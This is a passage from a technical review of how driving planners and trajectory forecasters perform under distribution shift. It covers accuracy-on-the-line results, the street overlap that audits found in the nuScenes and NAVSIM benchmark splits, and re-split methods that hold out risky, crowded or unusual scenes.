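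Weighting also requires overlapping support, because p(x) is zero for any situation outside the support of P, which leaves the weight undefined. The right response to each situation must be the same in both domains too. *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Mohri, defines the sample-bias problem as one where the right answers are the same in both domains and the training support lies inside the target's. To estimate performance in use, however, the target's support must lie inside the training support. A move from a town without roundabouts to one that has them fits Mohri's definition, but weighting can't correct for it.

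### Accuracy on the line

The two planners and the error bound concern the worst case, and real models might behave much better. If the planner with the best held-out score were usually also the best in new conditions, a fixed split would provide useful evidence about performance under shift.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found such a pattern in image recognition. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and scored each on a held-out test set and on a shifted one. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the points in many cases fell close to a straight line.

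The axes of these plots use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy with the matching position on a bell curve, so 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
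| ImageNet (larger photographs) | A re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras), models pretrained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, training for longer or on more data of the same kind moved a model along the line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy under shift, but not off it. This weakens any claim that held-out accuracy is generally uninformative about accuracy under shift.

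Miller and colleagues also proved that the pattern must appear in a simplified setting, where the data form two bell-shaped clouds and the shift moves them in a random direction. For linear classifiers, probit accuracy after the shift is then nearly a fixed multiple of probit accuracy before it. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the model. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the relation can fail. Planners A and B are therefore consistent with the line, because we chose the situations outside the support knowing where B would fail.

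Even when the models fall on a perfect line, their held-out scores alone determine only their order under the shift. Suppose two shifts produce perfect lines through zero on the probit scale, one with a slope of 0.9 and the other with a slope of 0.5. A model with 97.7% held-out accuracy would drop to 96.4% under the first shift and 84.1% under the second, a loss of 1.3 points in one case and 13.6 in the other. The order might be enough for a buyer choosing between two planners, but someone deciding whether a planner is safe enough to use in a new city needs to know the size of the loss. That depends on the slope, which can't be calculated from held-out scores alone.

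*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates that size without labels. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on familiar data and on shifted data. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement does too, and the agreement line can be used to predict shifted accuracy. The method still needs unlabelled data from the new domain, and it can mislead. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that models tend to make the same mistakes when they rely on a spurious correlation, a cue that happens to go with the right answer in training. They then agree more often than their accuracy would suggest.

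### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues also reported clear exceptions. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting cancer, the shifted test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Adding ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images cut R² to 0.44, while noise with the same statistical structure as the images left it at 0.93. The relation in the wildlife data also became less regular when they split the familiar data into training and test sets differently.

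Near-duplicate test images might explain some of the scatter in Camelyon17, where many images come from the same slide or hospital. Miller and colleagues imitated this in CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, and the scores under distribution shift became much more variable. Test scenes from a few drives could have a similar effect.

D'Amour and colleagues had already shown that models with nearly the same held-out score can differ much more under distribution shift. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard score did little to predict which copies would do better on these images. The size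 of the effect depended on the shift. On ObjectNet, which has photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only about 0.2 points.

These results are compatible with the line. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from weak to strong, and across a range that wide, higher held-out accuracy usually goes with higher accuracy under shift. The copies in the seed experiment differed in held-out accuracy by only a fraction of a point. Planners near the top of a leaderboard are more like those copies, so their order there is weaker evidence about their order under shift.

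When a problem is underspecified, models that do well in the new conditions and models that do badly can have the same held-out score. The problem is worse if improving the held-out score reduces performance under shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in the Camelyon17 dataset in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to be less accurate on data from the new hospital. They also found some degree of inverse relation in four of five other datasets.

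Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse relation. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. A developer who followed standard practice and chose the version with the best validation score would have rejected versions that worked better at the new hospital.

Teney and colleagues attribute these reversals to cues that help in one distribution and mislead in the other. For example, an image classifier might learn to recognize cows by the grass around them, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the relation.

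An average over a shifted test set can also hide a reversal, in which models with higher held-out accuracy do worse on some group of examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched standard shifted test sets for such groups. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 within a group of 55,000 of those images. In a set of object sketches, the largest such group contained only 6% of the images.

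Because their method looks for the most negative correlation, the search itself might have produced some of the reversals, so they checked the groups on models they had not used to select them. Neither random groups of images nor groups of the hardest images showed the reversal. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as chance, but users still can't know in advance whether the cases they will meet resemble a group where the correlation reverses.

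Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, go further and argue that a strong positive line is a sign of an unsuitable test, because it should not appear under the conditions they set out for a test to expose reliance on spurious correlations. This is a reasonable criticism of benchmarks meant for that purpose, but the line can still be useful to someone who expects only mild shifts like those in the benchmark.

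Held-out accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs, an ability that *Robust imitative planning* depends on. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that detection improved as held-out accuracy rose to about 76%, then declined very slightly as accuracy rose further.

Miller and colleagues mention driving in different cities as a reason to study shift, but they tested no planners. Planners may well have their own misleading cues. For example, a planner that memorises the streets in its training data, a risk that Canevaro and colleagues raised, could score higher on held-out scenes from those streets but no higher in a new city. Tests in new cities would be needed to show whether planners rank the same there, and plotting a line for them would require scores from several planners in both places.

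## What audits of public driving datasets found in their splits

Researchers who audited the splits of public driving datasets found two faults. The first is that training and test scenes often share streets, because the cars that made the recordings drove the same few roads many times. A planner can then gain from memorising those streets, so the test overstates how well it copes even with new scenes of the same kind. The second is that test scenes show the same sort of driving as training scenes. A split with this fault can't measure distribution shift, even if no streets repeat.

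### Test streets that appear in training

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) studied online mapping, in which a model draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from its current sensor data, without a stored map. Most of this research uses nuScenes or Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities. The publishers of both datasets split their recordings by time. This keeps the same parked car from appearing in the same place in training and test data, as a fair test of object detection requires. But road markings stay in place between drives, so a mapping model can be tested on the same markings it saw in training.

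Lilja and colleagues measured the distance from each validation and test sample to the nearest training sample. In nuScenes, which covers only about 5 square kilometres, 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the shares were 45.0% and 41.9%. The first Argoverse dataset was split geographically, but its larger successor was not.

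Lilja and colleagues then made two kinds of geographic split. In the first, they drew regions by hand within each city and assigned each one to training, validation or testing, which cut the overlap to about 1% in nuScenes and zero in Argoverse 2. In the second, they held out whole cities or districts. They scored models by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100, and treated a predicted line as correct if it lay within a set distance of the true one, using limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The table shows the results for MapTRv2, a leading camera-based model.

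| Dataset | Supplied split | New streets, same cities | Held-out cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

On nuScenes, MapTRv2 lost 46.5 points when tested on new streets in the same cities, and the average loss across the models was over 35. On Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 lost about 10 points when tested on new streets and about 10 more when the cities were also new, so the two changes had similar effects. The last nuScenes figure doesn't measure performance in a new city, because both versions of that test hold out districts of Singapore and keep Boston and the rest of Singapore in training.

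Some of the drop might only reflect harder test streets, because each version of a model had its own test set. Two other findings suggest that the models had memorized streets. Models trained on the supplied split correctly drew road edges and dividers that no camera could see, some of them behind trucks, even though the models used images from only a single moment. When Lilja and colleagues also gave MapTRv2 four times as many training frames from the same nuScenes drives, its validation score rose by as much as 24.9 points on the supplied split but by at most 0.7 on the new one. Extra pictures of a street evidently help only if the model is tested on that street. Extra streets were more useful. Adding the validation scenes to the training data, an increase of about 20%, raised the test score on the new split from 26.2 to 28.7.

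The supplied split had also influenced design choices. A mapping model has to convert camera images into a view from above, and an earlier comparison on the supplied split had favoured a method called GKT for this step. On the new nuScenes split, BEVFormer did slightly better than GKT (20.6 against 19.0), but the differences were too small to show which method was better. Training MapTRv2 to estimate depth as a side task had added 3.2 points on the supplied nuScenes split. On the new splits, it brought no significant gain on nuScenes and no gain on Argoverse 2.

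However, the ranking of whole models barely changed, so someone who used the supplied split only to choose between published models would mostly have chosen well. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition.

Another mapping model, StreamMapNet, came with its own geographic split. Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MapLightning*, found that 2.1% of that split's nuScenes validation samples still lay close to training samples, compared with 0.9% in the within-city split from Lilja and colleagues. Their own model, MapLightning, scored 77.7 on the supplied split, 45.8 on StreamMapNet's and 35.3 on the within-city split. The two geographic splits differ in overlap by only 1.2 percentage points, far too little to explain a 10-point difference in score, so the choice of held-out streets must matter a good deal. The supplied split also hid differences between models. MapLightning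 led an earlier model, MapTracker, by 1.6 points there and by 7.8 points on the within-city split, although Zheng and colleagues retrained MapTracker for the second comparison.

The within-city split removes near-repeats but doesn't test distribution shift. Lilja and colleagues balanced weather, time of day and type of neighbourhood across its three parts so that the test streets would resemble the training streets in everything but location. MapTRv2's score of 26.2 is therefore a better measure of out-of-sample performance than its 72.7. To measure a specified shift, an evaluator has to divide the data by city or by scene content.

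### What carries over from mapping to planning

Whether a planner can benefit from the same fault depends on its input. Planners in the nuPlan simulator receive a map, so they don't need to recall the road layout and can't gain in quite the same way as a mapping model. They might still learn habits tied to one place, such as slowing down outside a particular hotel. End-to-end planners, which use one trained system to turn sensor data into a path, usually have to work out the road layout, so remembering a street helps them as much as it helps a mapping model.

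*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) compares results on two nuScenes splits for SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that draws a map as one of its training tasks. When the split changed from the supplied one to a geographic one, SparseDrive's mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3, its average path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. The test streets changed along with the training streets, so the loss of memorised streets may not explain all of the tenfold rise in collisions.

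### Planning on nuScenes without looking at the road

Fong and colleagues recounted that a planner could get a top open-loop score on nuScenes by using the car's own motion, without having memorized the street. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built such a planner in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. It was a small neural network whose only input was 21 numbers: the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average distance from the human path was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a leading camera-based planner.

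The command revealed part of the answer because Zhai and colleagues, following common practice, set it to "left" or "right" whenever the human driver went on to move more than 2 metres sideways in the next three seconds. But without the command the error was still only 0.35 metres. The planners' collision rates were also close. The network's rate was 0.19% and VAD's was 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check was so coarse that it flagged about 2% of the recorded human drives, none of which involved a collision.

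Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, also removed the past positions, because a human driver had produced them. Their version, Ego-MLP, used only speed, acceleration, turning and the command. It had an error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, another well-known camera-based planner. A rule that kept the car going straight at its current speed had an error of 0.83 metres, lower than the 1.03 metres UniAD had without information about the car's own motion.

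Li and colleagues fed the planner VAD blank images. Its object detection failed completely, but its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the original images but overstated the car's speed by 50%, the error rose to 3.20 metres.

The mix of scenes explains most of this. Li and colleagues classed 73.9% of nuScenes as straight driving, and Zhai and colleagues found that nearly 70% of headings in the training set stayed within about 11 degrees of straight ahead. Holding out different streets wouldn't fix the problem, because Ego-MLP receives no input that identifies the street.

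A lopsided mix of scenes can also mislead designers. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to a simple camera-based planner of their own, its average path error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, so a developer relying on that number would have dropped the task. Yet in turns, which make up only 13% of the evaluation scenes, the same change cut the collision rate from 2.25% to 0.78%. It also made the planner's paths cross the road edge less often. Ego-MLP, which uses no cameras, had a road-edge crossing rate of 2.93%, worse than both UniAD and VAD, so the cameras were helping in a way that the usual scores did not show.

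Published planning errors on nuScenes weren't always comparable. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that the code for VAD and an earlier planner, ST-P3, calculated errors and collisions differently from UniAD's. These audits matter less now. nuScenes is still used, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats open-loop scores only as auxiliary indicators.

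### The same streets in a newer benchmark

Much of the comparison between end-to-end planners has moved to NAVSIM, which uses nuPlan recordings but leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. The planner is given a moment from a recorded drive and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then carries out that path while other road users move as they did in the recording. The planner cannot replan along the way, so NAVSIM's first version is between an open-loop and a closed-loop test. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the formula for its score, which is a simpler version of nuPlan's closed-loop score that leaves out whether the car keeps to the speed limit and drives in the right direction.

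The filter did what its makers wanted. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, list a score of 66.4 out of 100 for a network that knows only the car's own motion, and 93.7 for DrivoR, one of the best camera-based planners. (Human drivers get 94.8.)

Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the NAVSIMv1 test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene, so most of the test set repeats streets from training. They made a geographic split with an overlap of 0.2%, keeping all four cities in every part, and trained each of four planners once on the original split and once on the new one. They then compared the two versions of each planner on the same 7,941 scenes that neither had seen in training, a control the mapping studies lacked.

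The table's last two columns give the gap between the versions, in points. One covers the 6,769 scenes where a training drive from the supplied split passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and the other covers the remaining 1,172.

| Planner | Input | Trained on supplied split | Trained on geographic split | Gap on visited streets | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras, lidar | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
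| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.02 | 77.19 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.16 | 89.72 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | Own motion only | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

For the three planners with sensors, the advantage appeared only on streets that the training drives had visited. If the supplied training data had simply improved their driving, the advantage would have appeared everywhere. (Latent TransFuser's negative figure comes from about ten drives in Singapore.) Much of the loss came from complete failures, with the share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rising from 5.4% to 10.6%. Removing DiffusionDrive's mapping task left its gap almost unchanged, so it must have learned the places without being explicitly trained to do so. There is less evidence for DrivoR, which Poh and colleagues trained only once on each split.

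Comparing ordinary benchmark scores would have missed most of this. When each version was evaluated on its own split's test set, DiffusionDrive's score dropped only 2.1 points and Ego-MLP's rose 2.3, because the two test sets contain different mixes of scenes.

Löwens and colleagues gave further evidence of how much NAVSIM rewards knowledge of a place. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored encodings of what cameras had seen on up to ten earlier training drives within 20 metres. The planner couldn't see the traffic around it, but it scored 91.1, compared with 72.9 when it had neither cameras nor stored encodings. It did so partly by driving slowly where traffic is usually dense. This planner needs the car's exact position, which NAVSIM doesn't supply and Löwens and colleagues had to add. The result shows that knowledge of a place can earn a high score on NAVSIM, but not whether ordinary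 planners earn theirs that way.

Löwens and colleagues doubted that memorisation raises planners' scores. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on NAVSIM's second version didn't fall. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on the recorded scenes of the first version, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. The two teams used different planners, and part of the second version's test consists of artificially rendered views from positions the car never occupied, where remembering the original drive may help less. The 11-point loss could also come partly from Pittsburgh's own roads and driving habits. The comparison on identical scenes is better evidence of memorisation, but it covers only recorded scenes, and Poh and colleagues leave open whether memorisation also helps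 on rendered ones.

Some newer benchmarks are harder to pass from memory. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA with 220 routes, Löwens and colleagues found that replacing camera input with memories caused a much larger drop in performance. Waymo has released a dataset for end-to-end planners that concentrates on rare and difficult situations. This addresses the excess of straight driving, but it tests distribution shift only if those situations are rarer in the training data than in the test data, or absent from training.

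### Why hidden answers make shift harder to test

Publishers often keep the answers for the test scenes private and score submissions on their own server, which is a sensible defence against cheating. NAVSIM's first version shows what can happen without it. *Driving on Registers* (2026), which introduced DrivoR, describes a practice of generating several plans for a scene, scoring them all against the ground truth and keeping the best. The benchmark is not meant to be used this way, and a real car could not choose its path like this.

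But access to the answers also allowed Poh and colleagues to move scenes between training and testing. When the answers are private, outsiders can't train on the official test scenes or score a planner on only the test scenes far from any training street. They get only the totals the publisher chose to report. Lilja and colleagues could reuse the nuScenes test scenes only because the publisher had released the map for them. They acknowledge that reusing these scenes causes difficulties for models that also learn to detect objects, since the scenes' object annotations remain private.

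Public data don't always solve the problem. NAVSIM's second version has rendered views only for the scenes its makers selected, and Poh and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a new scene takes one to two hours. A geographic test set of 500 scenes would therefore take 500 to 1,000 hours to process before anyone could score a planner on it.

Leaderboards also tend to fix the test data but not the training data. The NAVSIM comparison in *Driving on Registers* includes a planner trained on ten times as much data as the default training set. Unless its developers say where the extra data was recorded, outsiders can't tell which test streets are new to it, and two planners on adjacent lines of the table may be tested under quite different amounts of shift.

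A publisher could keep the answers private and still build in a shift, as *Shifts* did, but outsiders could then measure only the shifts the publisher included. An engineer worried about a shift the publisher left out, such as roundabouts, would need to control the split or use a different test.

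## Splitting existing data so that the test part differs

An engineer who has both the recordings and the answers can re-split a public dataset so that the test part differs from the training part in a chosen way. The mapping audits split by location. Other researchers have held out crowded scenes, risky scenes and unusual road layouts for testing. The driving results below all come from forecasting models, which predict where road users will go. The same method would work for planners, but forecasts are only one of a planner's inputs, so a 10% rise in forecasting error doesn't mean 10% worse driving.

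### Describing scenes and withholding the tail

In *ControlledShifts*, Ingrid Navarro and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University define the method generally with two functions. The first, c, describes each scene s by a number or a list of numbers, e = c(s), such as the number of pedestrians. The second, f, compares e with the descriptions of all the other scenes and labels the scene "seen" or "unseen". Usually f puts a tail of the distribution in the unseen part, such as the 15% of scenes with the most pedestrians. The evaluator trains and validates models on the seen part and tests them on the unseen part.

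c determines which kind of shift the test measures, and f determines which scenes count as unfamiliar. The training and test parts come from the same cars and sensors, so a change of equipment can't explain a drop in performance.

The evaluator has to train every model from scratch, because a model already trained on the whole dataset has learned from the scenes that f withholds, and its score on them does not measure how well it handles distribution shift. A single component can cause the same problem. In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) used a neural network to compress each road user's situation into 16 numbers, and grouped these to decide what to withhold. That network had also learned from the test examples, so they retrained it on the training part alone before giving such numbers to a forecasting model as input.

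Retraining takes so much computing that Navarro and colleagues, who needed 20 training runs to try five models on four splits, cut the largest model from 60 million parameters to 27 million. Retraining also changes what the test measures, because a company would train its finished planner on all its data, including the tail. A re-split therefore shows how well a design handles a known gap in its training data, and the evaluator has to assume that it would handle the unknown gaps in the full dataset similarly.

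### Four ways to divide the Waymo data

Navarro and colleagues took about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and divided them four times into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. One division was random, and the other three withheld scenes according to background agents, safety relevance and road layout.

The background-agent split uses labels from *CausalAgents* (2022), in which people marked the road users that influenced the self-driving car's behaviour. The rest are background agents, such as a car parked on a side street. Navarro and colleagues withheld the scenes with the most background agents, then deleted those agents from the test copies. A model that attends only to relevant road users should make the same forecast with or without the background agents.

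To split by safety relevance, they scored each scene's risk from the car's point of view and withheld the riskiest 15%. To split by road layout, they turned each map into a network of connected lanes, grouped the networks into ten clusters by shape, and withheld the clusters most clearly separated from the rest.

They tested four forecasting models with between 1.5 and 27 million parameters. A much smaller naive model received only the past motion of the vehicle being forecast, with no map and no other road users. Each model predicted six paths and assigned a confidence to each. The error in the table is the final displacement error of the closest path plus (1 − p)², where p is the confidence in that path, so the error is slightly higher when that confidence is low. The figures are percentage changes from the validation part to the test part.

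| Model | Random split | Background agents | Safety relevance | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.2 | +11.4 | +2.9 | −4.2 |
| AutoBot | −0.6 | +21.7 | +17.0 | +28.7 |
| SceneTransformer | +0.9 | +23.4 | +7.8 | +16.7 |
| Wayformer | +0.5 | +20.2 | +9.8 | +7.9 |
| MTR | 0.0 | +21.2 | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Mean | +0.4 | +19.6 | +9.3 | +11.3 |

On the random split, performance barely changes between the two samples, as the theory of held-out tests predicts for data from the same source. The other three splits use the same recordings and models, but each produces a clear generalization gap. The published means include the naive model, which isn't a serious competitor. Without that model, the means would be 21.6%, 10.9% and 15.1%.

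The gap depends on the measure as well as the split. When the riskiest scenes were withheld, the share of scenes in which a forecast path came too close to another road user rose by 25.6% on average, while the share in which all six paths missed rose by only 2.0%.

### Scores for quality and stability

A weak model's performance may drop little under distribution shift because it was already poor. Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two robustness scores. Quality compares the model's performance with that of the naive model, and stability compares it with the model's own performance on the random split.

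To calculate quality for one measure of error, divide the naive model's error by the tested model's error, once for the seen scenes and once for the unseen ones, and take the geometric mean of the two ratios. For Wayformer's final displacement error on the background-agent split, this gives:

- seen: 11.364 / 2.426 = 4.68
- unseen: 12.758 / 2.944 = 4.33
- quality: √(4.68 × 4.33) = 4.5

Wayformer's forecasts end about four and a half times closer to the truth than the naive model's. Its published quality score on this split is lower, at 3.1, because the score averages five measures, including collision rate, on which Wayformer does worse than the naive model.

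Stability uses the same formula, with the model's own errors on the random split in the numerator. Wayformer's ratios for final displacement error are 2.306 / 2.426 = 0.95 and 2.327 / 2.944 = 0.79, which gives a stability of 0.87. A score below 1 means the model did worse than on the random split.

Wayformer's stability rises to 0.92 when averaged over all five measures. The increase comes from the collision rate, which has a ratio of 1.14. But the test copies contain no background agents, so some of this apparent stability could come from the editing, which may have left fewer vehicles to hit.

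Measuring stability also requires comparing two separate training runs, and Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split. Single runs seem to vary a good deal. Averaged over the seen and unseen scenes, the naive model's final error was about 10.6 metres on the random split and 8.0 metres on the road-layout split, while Wayformer's rose from 2.3 metres to about 2.7. Both splits divide the same collection, so each model's two averages should be close. Small differences in stability between models are therefore hard to interpret. The percentages in the table are more reliable because each compares a single trained model's errors on two sets of scenes.

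The naive model has the highest average stability of the five, but its forecasts end 8 to 13 metres from the true position, so stability alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

### New scenes or harder scenes

Navarro and colleagues attribute all the differences they report to the shift they induced, but examples from the tail of a distribution are often harder as well as less familiar. A model may forecast a crowded junction poorly because its training data contained few crowds, or because crowds are hard to forecast. More training data would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

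The naive model provides a rough check because it receives no data on background agents, so deleting them can't affect its forecasts. Yet its error rose by 11.4% on that split, about half the rise for the other models. The vehicles in the withheld scenes must move in ways that are harder to forecast or less like the training data. A large part of the gap may therefore be unrelated to how models treat irrelevant road users.

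It is also unclear whether the test scenes contained background agents. The method section says that these agents were removed from the test copies, while the appendix describes a test full of them. If the method section is right, the models were trained with background agents and tested without them. Scoring the models on the withheld scenes before and after removing the agents would have separated the effect of the removal from the effect of the scenes themselves.

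The road-layout split gives the best evidence that unfamiliarity matters by itself. Its withheld layouts are simpler than the rest, mostly long, straight roads with few crossings. The naive model's final error fell by 4.6% on them, but the other four models got worse, and greater difficulty is unlikely to explain why.

In the risky scenes, the naive model's error rose by only 2.9%, against 7.8% to 17.0% for the others. This gap is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity than it looks, because the risk comes mostly from other road users, and the naive model gets no information about them. The scenes could still be harder for a model that has to react to those road users.

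A better check would have required no extra training. The models from the random split had trained on crowded scenes, risky scenes and unusual layouts in their normal proportions. The published overlap of 8% between test parts implies that roughly 1,000 of the scenes withheld in each shifted split also fell into the random test part. Testing the random-split models on those scenes would have shown how difficult the scenes were for a model trained on some similar ones. Navarro and colleagues don't report this comparison, so their results don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of novelty.

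### Withholding the riskiest scenes

In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of withholding risky scenes. They scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes and withheld the riskiest 20%. Their score combines ordinary signs of danger, such as hard braking and a short time to collision, with a what-if test. The test extends each road user's motion along its lane at constant speed, as if the driver had stopped paying attention, and checks what would have happened. A scene in which someone brakes early and avoids trouble can therefore score as risky.

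Two forecasting models, MTR and A-VRNN, were trained on the remaining scenes. The collision rate is the average number of other road users' recorded paths that a predicted path runs into. It rose from 0.044 on familiar scenes to 0.100 on the risky ones for MTR, and from 0.042 to 0.099 for A-VRNN. On a random split, neither model's rate changed by more than 2%.

However, MTR's forecasts were almost as accurate. Its average displacement error rose from 0.72 to 0.74 metres, and its final error stayed at 1.59 metres. Where road users pass close to one another, an error of 1.59 metres is more likely to put a forecast in someone else's path. Even the recorded human paths, which a perfect forecast would match, had a measured collision rate of 0.017 in the risky scenes and 0.005 in the others. So the collision rate could have doubled because the risky scenes leave less room for error, rather than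 because they were unfamiliar.

In the later experiment by Navarro and colleagues, MTR's final error did rise in risky scenes, by 10.6%. The two studies scored risk differently, and the later one had less than a third as many scenes for training and validation. A larger training set may contain enough moderately risky scenes to prepare a model for the riskiest ones, but neither study tested this.

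Stoler and colleagues also tried an older split that groups scenes by features such as lane shape. On that split, MTR's average displacement error rose from 0.69 to 0.71 metres, but its collision rate fell by 15%. The same model on the same recordings can therefore look much more dangerous under one shift and a little safer under another.

### New combinations of familiar elements

A scene can also be new because it combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way. A model may have seen many cars approaching stop signs and many cyclists crossing from the right, but never both at once. In *LongComp*, Stoler and colleagues tested how much this matters. They gave each road user in their Waymo sample one of eleven labels for its own situation (such as its speed, lane and distance to a stop sign) and one of eleven for its position relative to others, which makes 121 possible pairs.

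They then made two splits. In the "closed-world" test, both labels of every test example appear somewhere in training, but never together. In the "open-world" test, at least one label never appears in training. A small version of MTR had errors 5.0% higher on new combinations of labels than on familiar ones, and 14.7% higher when at least one label was new. New combinations therefore seem to raise error much less than new labels do.

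Stoler and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty, which they measured by the error of a Kalman filter, here a simple formula that assumes each road user will continue its current motion. By this measure, both test sets were about 20% harder than the matching validation sets. They sorted examples into levels of difficulty and averaged the error over the levels, so that having more hard examples wouldn't by itself raise the overall error.

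The errors behind the percentages are less clear-cut. The table gives them in metres.

| Test | Average error, familiar | Average error, new | Final error, familiar | Final error, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations | 2.11 | 2.11 | 4.63 | 4.99 |
| New elements | 1.97 | 2.12 | 4.33 | 5.15 |

The average errors on the new examples are almost identical in the two tests. The gap is larger for new elements mainly because the model in that test did better on its familiar examples. This may be because Stoler and colleagues withheld the hardest groups, and the open-world split removed those groups from the familiar part entirely. If so, the gap between new and familiar examples still reflects difficulty as well as novelty, despite the adjustment.

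Another weakness is that Stoler and colleagues split the data by road user, so a cyclist in the test part may come from the same scene as a car in the training part. The model would then have trained on some of the same street and traffic that appear in a supposedly unfamiliar example.

### New exits and new maps

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, made a much harsher re-split of INTERACTION, a public dataset of real driving. They trained on 1,948 examples of vehicles that all left a roundabout by the same exit, then tested on vehicles using every exit. In a second experiment, they trained on 39,764 examples covering all the exits of that map and tested on other maps.

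They compared two kinds of forecaster. One was a neural network that learned to continue recorded paths. The other assumed that drivers want to make progress, keep a safe distance and drive smoothly. It learned from the data how much weight drivers give each aim, then calculated the path that best satisfied them. Both received the route that the vehicle would follow, so neither had to predict which exit it would take. The table gives the average displacement error in metres.

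| Test | Network, familiar | Network, new | Planning-based, familiar | Planning-based, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.53 | 2.96 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.82 | 1.06 |

The network's error on the new exits was more than five times its error on familiar ones. It sometimes forecast sharp turns towards the familiar exit, or paths straight through obstacles. The planning-based forecaster's error rose by only 11%, which suggests that the new exits weren't much harder to forecast in general. This check is informal, because different things might be hard for the two forecasters.

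The ranking also reversed. A developer who relied on the familiar data would have picked the network, which had nearly four times the planning-based forecaster's error on the new exits. Miller and colleagues found that image classifiers usually keep their order under shift, but most of their models learned in broadly similar ways. A forecaster with built-in assumptions about driving need not follow the same trend.

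In a third experiment, Sun and colleagues added random noise to the recorded positions, which raised the network's error from 0.36 to 7.09 metres. That experiment alters the test scenes instead of choosing different ones, so it tests tolerance of bad measurements more than unfamiliar driving. They acknowledge that they used very basic models and didn't study how better forecasts would change a robot's own planning.

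### A dataset published with a shift in it

The Russian technology company Yandex, which published *Shifts*, split the data itself. The dataset has 600,000 driving scenes, and its standard training part contains 388,406 from Moscow in dry weather. Andrey Malinin and colleagues gave baseline results for two forecasting versions of robust imitative planning (RIP), which some of them had helped develop.

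For five copies of the simpler version, the average displacement error, weighted by the model's confidence in each path, was 26% higher in Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv (1.30 metres) than on new Moscow scenes (1.03 metres). On the development data, where the shifted scenes come from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, it was only 12% higher, so the gap on one shifted test set is a poor predictor of the gap on another.

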